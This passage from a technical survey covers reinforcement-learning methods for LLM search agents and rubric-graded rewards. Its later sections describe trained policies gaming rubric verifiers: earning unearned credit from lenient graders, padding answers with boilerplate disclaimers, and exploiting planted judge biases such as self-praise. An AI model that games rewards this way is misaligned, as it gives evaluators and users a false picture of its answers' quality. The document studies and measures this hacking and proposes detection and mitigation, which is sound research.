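Tao and colleagues explain the logarithm by comparing two calls that each reduce the gap by 0.1. A call that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns log(5.1/5.0), or 0.02. A call that reduces it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or 0.69. With the offset of 0.1 used in training, the first call raises the typical probability per answer token from 0.67% to 0.74%, and the second raises it from 90% to 100%. The offset also keeps the gap from reaching zero, where the credit would be infinite.

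### Padding and the three-call window

The one-step credits telescope like the bonuses in potential-based shaping, so over *T* calls

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\delta_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_T}$$

A search that returns nothing useful leaves the gap unchanged and scores 0. A detour that widens the gap from 2 to 4 and then narrows it back to 2 scores −0.69 and +0.69, which cancel out. The agent therefore can't increase its total by adding calls. Delta has the same property for the steps of a mathematical solution.

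*V* resembles a potential in the shaping theorem but doesn't meet the theorem's condition that end states have zero potential. The policy is therefore rewarded for ending in a state where the frozen model can easily predict the correct answer. It might collect some of this reward without finding evidence, for instance by naming many candidate answers in its queries. Tao and colleagues do not test for this.

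The version they used in training also gives up exact telescoping. A search often returns only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one of them, so one-step credit would go almost entirely to the second call. Each call therefore gets a weighted average over a window of three calls:

$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k + 0.8\,\delta_{k+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}$$

Suppose one call in a long rollout earns a one-step credit of 2 and all the others earn 0. If that call comes first, it gets 0.82, which is also the total. If two useless searches come before it, those searches get 0.52 and 0.66, and the total rises to 2. The formula doesn't distinguish a search that led to the decisive page from one that merely came shortly before it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up the exact property so that credit would reach earlier calls.

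The credit is then added to the GRPO advantage of the whole rollout with a weight of 0.2:

$$A_k = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.2\,c_k$$

The last three calls get an extra share of the outcome advantage. For earlier calls, the correction is small because its weight is only 0.2. In one transition in the paper, the average log-probability rose from −5.12 to −1.57. With the training offset, this gives a one-step credit of 1.14. If the next two calls add nothing, *c* is 0.47 and the call gains 0.09. In the failed rollout described at the start, its advantage would rise from −0.38 to −0.28, so the update would still discourage the useful call, but less strongly. If all eight rollouts fail with equal rewards, the same call gets an advantage of +0.09, whereas GRPO would give it zero.

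### Results on four benchmarks

A language model wrote the training questions from related documents in an offline collection, disguising names and dates so that a simple keyword search would fail. A separate call to a language model then answered each question from the documents alone, and the researchers kept the question only if this answer matched the original. The agents had tools for searching, opening a document and finding text in it. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the released Qwen3 models, without first training them to imitate example searches.

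BrowseComp-Plus tests the agents on a fixed collection of documents with the same kind of search engine as in training. The other three benchmarks use live web search, and xbench-DeepSearch is in Chinese. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
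| GRPO | 30.0 | 5.1 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 5.4 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 4.4 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 6.7 | 44.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| GRPO | 36.4 | 10.8 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| GSPO | 39.7 | 11.8 | 46.6 | 35.0 |
| GiGPO | 33.0 | 10.1 | 44.7 | 31.0 |
| TRACE | 42.6 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 45.0 |

The reward for the final answer accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. TRACE adds about 6 points to GRPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus at both model sizes. But on the larger model, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which doesn't assign credit to single calls, scored 39.7, only 2.9 points below TRACE. Each evaluation run on this benchmark has 830 rollouts, so chance alone gives a score near 40% a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. TRACE's first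 place in all eight comparisons is stronger evidence that it helps.

TRACE also learned faster than GRPO. On the larger model, its checkpoint after 160 training steps beat GRPO's after 200. The live-web scores remain well below those of Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size with its own data and training, which scored 43.4 on BrowseComp and 75.0 on xbench-DeepSearch.

Most rollouts may have been much shorter than the 60-call limit. In one evaluation run that Tao and colleagues analyse, the 830 rollouts contain 3,742 calls, an average of 4.5 each. The ten training rollouts in their appendix have between two and eight calls. A window of three calls covers much of a rollout this short, so it is less clear how well the method would work over dozens of calls.

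### The ablations and the weight of the turn reward

Tao and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time on the 4B model. Using the plain change in log-probability as the credit gave 32.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, dividing that change by the remaining gap gave 34.6, and the log-ratio gave 35.5. These are single runs, so the order of the last two could easily be due to chance. The log-ratio has some further support from a separate check on the 830 evaluation rollouts, where its summed credit had a correlation of 0.71 with a correct final answer, compared with 0.60 for the plain change.

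A longer window isn't always better. The longest one tested scored 28.9, slightly below GRPO, presumably because it rewards calls for progress they contributed little to.

Increasing the coefficient of the turn reward from 1 to 3 raised the score from 33.6 to 35.6. Higher values lowered it to 34.5 and then 31.1, which fits the explanation that the frozen model's predictions had begun to outweigh the correctness of the answer. Tao and colleagues do not explain how these coefficients relate to the weight of 0.2 in their stated settings. If the coefficient multiplies the credit directly, a value of 3 would raise the useful call in the failed rollout from −0.38 to about +1.0, and the update would strongly encourage that call. With a value of 0.2, the update would still discourage it. The sweep shows that too much turn reward lowers the score, but other developers can't use it to choose a weight.

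The choice of frozen model mattered little. A checkpoint from step 200 gave 36.1, and the starting model gave 35.6. An earlier method, IGPO, also rewards increases in the probability of the correct answer, but it measures that probability with the policy being trained. According to *ABSeeker* (2026), this makes its credit fluctuate with every update. Freezing the model prevents these fluctuations.

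### What a change in predictability measures

Some of the printed rollouts fit the idea well. In one, the agent had to find the manager of a British railway suicide-prevention programme. The calls that returned two plausible pages scored −1.03 and −1.04, and the call that returned the page naming him scored +6.05.

These printed numbers are probably not the credits used in training. With an offset of 0.1, a one-step credit of 6.05 would require a starting gap of more than 42, but the paper gives values of 5 to 11 elsewhere. The numbers fit plain changes in log-probability. The difference affects the claim that redundant checks earn almost nothing. In another rollout, the search that found the answer is listed at +6.39 and a later, redundant page check at +0.10. If the log-probability ended close to zero, the log-ratio credits would be about 2.2 and 0.5, so the check would earn almost a quarter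 as much as the search.

Another limit is that the credit reflects how a frozen copy of the starting policy responds to the text, and that copy can draw the same false conclusion as the agent. In one failed rollout, the question was how many of three women shared a certain surname, and the correct answer was 2. After six calls, the frozen copy gave that answer a high probability. The agent then searched an incomplete page for "Bush", got no matches, and answered 0. The search received a credit of −4.05, though its result would not have misled a more careful reader, because a missing name on an incomplete page proves little.

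Zhang classifies measures of this kind as predictive proxies. Finding out what a call contributed would require restoring the exact state before it, trying an alternative call and comparing the outcomes, which is rarely practical for an agent on the live web.

The method also needs a short answer that is known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of a reference output would work for a software patch that spans several files or for an open-ended request. For code, they suggest measuring progress by running it. SSPO, which *From Search to Decision* (2026) contrasts with TRACE, takes its signal from the steps where a teacher model and the policy disagree, but it needs evidence from the teacher and extra computation.

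### Separate values for turns and tokens: VETTA

A value network needs no reference answer because it learns from the reward itself. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, gave PPO's value network two outputs. One predicts the return before each response, and the other predicts it before each token. Their difference from what follows gives a turn advantage and a token advantage, which the method combines as

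$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\right)$$

where *k* numbers the response, *j* the token, and the bar marks the average over the response. If the turn advantage is 0.5 and three tokens have advantages of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, then with α = 1 the tokens get 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average is still 0.5, so the turn advantage alone decides how much credit the response gets, and the token advantages only distribute it.

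The table gives success rates in percent. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text, and ScienceWorld consists of simple science experiments. Turn-PPO estimates values only for whole responses. GiGPO compares the actions that different rollouts took in the same state. Two rollouts rarely reach the same state in web search, which may explain why GiGPO did worse than GRPO there but did well here.

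| Task | Model size | Best other method | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 86.1 (GiGPO) | 91.9 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 94.3 (Turn-PPO) | 95.5 |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 67.4 (GiGPO) | 73.8 |
| WebShop | 7B | 75.2 (GiGPO) | 76.0 |
| Sokoban, reward only for success | 3B | 78.1 (Turn-PPO) | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, more frequent rewards | 3B | 78.7 (Turn-PPO) | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 7B | 50.7 (Turn-PPO) | 52.2 |

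At 7 billion parameters, the lead is at most 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues repeated the sampling of answers on the first three tasks but did not repeat the training, so the results may depend on lucky training runs. They also used different values of α for different benchmarks.

On WebShop, success was 72.8% when the average was subtracted and 55.0% when it wasn't. But α was 3 in that test, so leaving the average in added three times its value to each response's credit. A smaller α might have reduced success less. A value network with only the first two of the model's 28 layers did better than the full one and took about 90% less time.

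### Reversing credit only where behaviour is bad: C³

A program can sometimes detect a bad action even when it can't identify a good one. *C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to detect invalid tool calls and repeated search queries. In one PPO run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in the passages these rules flagged had a positive advantage, so training was reinforcing them.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the value network then spreads its effect to other tokens. C³ leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage afterwards. If a token in a detected passage has a positive advantage *A*, its new advantage is

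$$\tilde A = -\,p\,q\,A$$

*p* is the average probability the policy gave the action's tokens, and *q* is 1 for an invalid call or an exact repetition and 0.5 for a near repetition. For example, an advantage of +0.6 on a nearly repeated query with *p* = 0.9 becomes −0.27. Negative advantages and the advantages of all other tokens do not change.

On seven sets of search questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 47.8% with PPO, 47.1% with PPO and a penalty in the reward, and 50.2% with PPO and C³. The penalty was meant to discourage repeated queries, but they appeared in 0.47% of rollouts with it, compared with 0.16% with plain PPO and 0.06% with C³.

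These rates are too low to explain the gain in accuracy. Of 51,713 questions, plain PPO repeated a query on about 82 and C³ on about 33, while the 2.4-point gain corresponds to more than a thousand questions. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by an average of just under 1 point on the other six benchmarks. With a GRPO variant in place of PPO, the overall gain was 0.9 points, and accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 2.2 points.

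How *p* was measured also had a large effect. The final checkpoints scored 50.6% with the arithmetic average of the token probabilities and 48.9% with the geometric average, although the two training curves nearly overlapped. Using each token's own probability gave 45.2%, below plain PPO's 47.6%. Jian and colleagues attribute that drop to punctuation and closing tags, which receive too much of the correction because their probabilities are high. Variation between runs could also explain part of the drop.

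On WebShop, success at the best checkpoint rose from 67.4% to 70.8% with PPO. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test tasks favours lucky results, and with 500 tasks each score can vary by about 2 points by chance. The training curves are more informative. PPO with the penalty and the GRPO variant without C³ deteriorated badly late in training, much like the runs in *RAGEN*. Neither run with C³ deteriorated this way in the period tested.

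## Rubrics graded by a language model in medicine and science

Search agents can train on questions with short, known answers. A reply to a patient who asks about chest pain must cover several things correctly, so a program can't grade it by comparing it with a stored answer. But a doctor can list what a good reply should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists into a reward.

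### From a checklist to a score

Their method gives each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model, the verifier, reads a response and marks each criterion *j* as met (*c*ⱼ = 1) or not met (*c*ⱼ = 0). If *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps every rubric's reward between 0 and 1. A maths problem with a checkable answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

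Suppose a user asks why haemoglobin often falls during pregnancy, and the rubric has three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2. Response B mentions that plasma volume increases but doesn't compare this with the increase in red cells.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 5 | met | half met |
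| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | met | met |
| Advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 2 | not met | met |
| Score from an accurate verifier | | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score if the verifier credits the half-met criterion | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If these two responses are the whole GRPO group, an accurate verifier gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The single wrong mark swaps these advantages, so the update makes B, the vaguer answer, more probable.

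Few expert-written rubrics existed, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them from reference answers. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The models labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to check its responses against the rubrics.

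In one version, the verifier reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. This version did best overall, and the table compares it with ratings that used other information. The policies were trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

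| What the verifier saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9 |
| a reference answer | 31.7 |
| a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| a physician's rubric | 34.8 |
| a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

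In the main comparison, rubrics produced relative gains over ratings without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that suit GPT-4o-mini as a grader.

### A weak verifier, a strong one and a panel

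Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the training verifier from the evaluation. They work at Scale AI, as does Gunjal, a co-author. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run.

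A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the policy's responses against the same rubrics. Training did not use the panel's marks. The training reward and the panel's reward use the same responses, criteria and weights, so any difference between them comes from the marking. The next table compares each verifier with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained policy, as a percentage of all criteria.

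| Verifier and field | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose steeply in both fields, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450. Training therefore improved the answers by the rubric's standard, but the training reward overstated the improvement.

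To find out how much of the new reward was unearned, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took every criterion that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated the exploitation rate:

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the first, and two of them reject the second. Only the first counts, because all three models must reject a criterion, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

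| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine with GPT-4o-mini, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting values of 39% and 63% probably reflect the verifier's ordinary errors more than anything the policy had learned. If GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, marks a criterion inconsistently, that criterion will repeatedly count as newly credited. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out while these errors continue, so interpreting it requires a separate measure of quality. For the medical runs, that measure is HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1 and reported in percent.

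| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 21.4 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as verifier | 21.4 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its table. Under the strong verifier, the score kept rising until step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

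The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally and reaches 100 when two graders always agree. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports calling it weak. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel models, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been correct. The comparison used responses from older GPT-4 models rather than from policies trained to satisfy a verifier.

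Each configuration had only one training run, so the error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in both fields and at all three policy sizes.

### Three kinds of verifier error

Across the four main runs, the verifiers gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted the explanations by kind of error. The last column illustrates each kind using the pregnancy criterion from the example.

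| Kind of error | Share (%) | What the verifier does | A response it might credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0 | accepts part of a requirement that has several parts | says plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6 | fills in something the response leaves out | says the blood is more dilute, but gives no reason |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4 | accepts a related idea or the right general topic | says that blood volume changes in pregnancy |

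In nearly all the errors of the first kind, 32.9% of the total, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. Splitting such criteria in two should reduce these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general limitations of rubric verification, not weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 described every error for both verifiers, and the way it describes errors could also make the two mixes look alike.

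### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The medical run with the strong verifier had fewer marking errors, but its answers raised a different concern. When the panel models compared the trained model with the untrained one using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

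| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might be wrong or bloated.

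During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the reward and the second subtracts less than 0.2. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of safety disclaimers present rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the rating for safety fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy such criteria with boilerplate, without reasoning about safety.

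This reward is misspecified by the definition used earlier, because even a perfect verifier would give the longer answer more credit. More accurate marking therefore can't solve the problem, but it did reduce the loss in quality. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

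The judging without a rubric was biased too, in favor of shorter answers. The instructions told the judging models to rate conciseness, to count false claims, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. On the scale for factual correctness, an answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest rating, no matter how many true claims it contains. An answer nearly three times as long will tend to do worse on this scale even if the same proportion of its claims is true. For individual prompts, meeting more inclusion criteria was correlated with more false claims (0.20) but not with a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). Much of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from the answers containing more claims. No clinicians compared the two sets of answers.

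The same trained model looked less bad on HealthBench prompts, where its answers were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner under both ways of judging.

The link between the weights and the padding is also only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt with its own average over eight checkpoints, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. After this adjustment, the share of inclusion criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with length, while the share of avoidance criteria met had none. But length, claims and inclusion criteria met all increase during training, so they would correlate even if something else about the training caused the padding. A direct test would retrain the policy with different weights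 or with added criteria against errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs the rubrics but no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and let it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. The policy then computes how probable each response *y* is with the rubric in view and without it. If ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

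$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\bar\ell(y \mid \text{prompt}) - \bar\ell(y \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\,\big]$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. Apart from sampling error, Δ is never positive, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric. When Δ is near zero, the policy answers in much the same way whether it is given only the prompt or the rubric as well.

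The gap between the policy with the rubric and without it can indicate quality because the policy answers well when it sees the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward for responses written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy never exceeded 0.38 without it. The responses written with the rubric are therefore a stable target, and the gap shows whether the policy is still getting closer to it.

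In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, Δ stopped improving midway through training, but the verifier's own reward was highest at or near the end. At the three policy sizes tested in medicine, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the peak of the training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The difference is small here, but it could be larger in a longer run.

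Δ can't reveal a problem with the rubric, because its target is the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### A judge with a planted bias

A real verifier may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to determine which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a single known bias in each run. They describe a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. As the true reward can't be observed, they used the score from an ordinary language-model judge in its place and added a bonus:

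$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response has a certain feature and to 0 otherwise. If the planted bias is self-praise, an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that praises itself gets 1.1 and beats a better answer with a score of 0.9.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They tested four biases on each dataset, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the gap between the two scores had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

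The delay seems to depend on how often the feature already appears in good answers. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
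| VerInstruct | a certain output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

When a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the policy soon produces it often enough to earn the bonus. The order is almost perfect, though there were only six runs. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that the policy finds only after several hundred steps.

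Hacking could leave the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. With the other two biases that led to hacking on this dataset, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, which is better than before training but worse than with the clean judge.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking without access to the clean score. Its estimates were on average 20 steps from the reference onset. This is encouraging, but each run had only one bias, with a large bonus that was either on or off, and several weak biases would be harder to find. The clean judge was also a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with its own biases.

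### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a generic criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with the same bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make such tricks less reliable by randomly leaving out part of the rubric at each training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All rollouts for a prompt share the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The verifier grades every criterion anyway, so the method needs no extra calls.

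Dropout adds noise to the advantage, especially when a response's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 10 points, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first response and 1.6 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvement than for a gain on one criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this as motivation for the method, not as an established mechanism.

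In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. In medicine, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it climbed to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

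The table gives Claude's scores in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Science scores improved in all six comparisons, by up to 7.0 points. The medical gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues ran only a few settings twice, including the 4B medical setting with 50% dropout. Its second run averaged 23.1, slightly below the result without dropout. The two runs differed by 3.1 points, more than the 2.0-point gain at 8B.

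Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the 8B model's score to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. At the other rates, dropout helped mainly late in training. The best checkpoint in medicine scored 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. Dropout therefore mostly gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training, as the bounded reward PAR does.

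Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. In one rubric, for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, two criteria require the answer to say that the injury is very rare after age 7. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so this requirement would disappear half the time. Block Dropout raised the 8B model's score by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science compared with ordinary dropout at the same rate. The largest reported gain, 2.8 points for the 4B model in medicine, is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaged over both runs of each method, it is about 0.9 points.

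Neither version can make up for a missing criterion, such as one that penalises padding. The tests also don't show whether dropout reduces padding, because Claude graded answers with the benchmarks' rubrics and did not compare answers without a rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before the policy trains. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model has written and repeats these steps:

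1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The verifier grades the response. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks whether the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. If so, another model revises the rubric to catch the defect. Each criterion has to test one requirement, which also guards against partial credit for compound criteria.
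4. The system keeps the revision if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only for Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion for the location. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

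Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses in which one response in each pair is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for ChasingTail, the best earlier method, and 70.11% for rubrics written in one go. This accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.80% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. The average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer rubrics do not explain the gain.

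They then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 general user queries. Training with RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Policy | Before training | Best other rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
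| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The leads are between 0.3 and 1.5 points, reported without error bars. Adjusting for length makes padding a less likely explanation, and Yang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. More direct evidence would come from tracking the verifier's score and a stronger judge's score through a long run, as the tests of Rubric Dropout did, preferably on medical questions.

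The method depends on the accuracy of the judge that confirms defects, because a mistaken verdict can add a bad criterion to the rubric. The attacker also runs before training and can't cover everything a policy will learn, which is a reason to keep revising rubrics during training.

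## Training research agents on generated rubrics

A research plan is harder to judge than a medical answer, which a doctor can usually check by reading it. The best evidence about a plan comes from experiments that nobody has run yet, and running them for every rollout would take far too long. Long research reports are also hard to judge, because a program can check that a cited page exists but not that the report covers its subject well. Developers have therefore trained agents for both tasks on rubrics that language models generate from published papers, search results or the policy's own attempts.

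### Goals and criteria taken from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write plans for research goals. They built the training data from papers in three steps:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three new insights in it.
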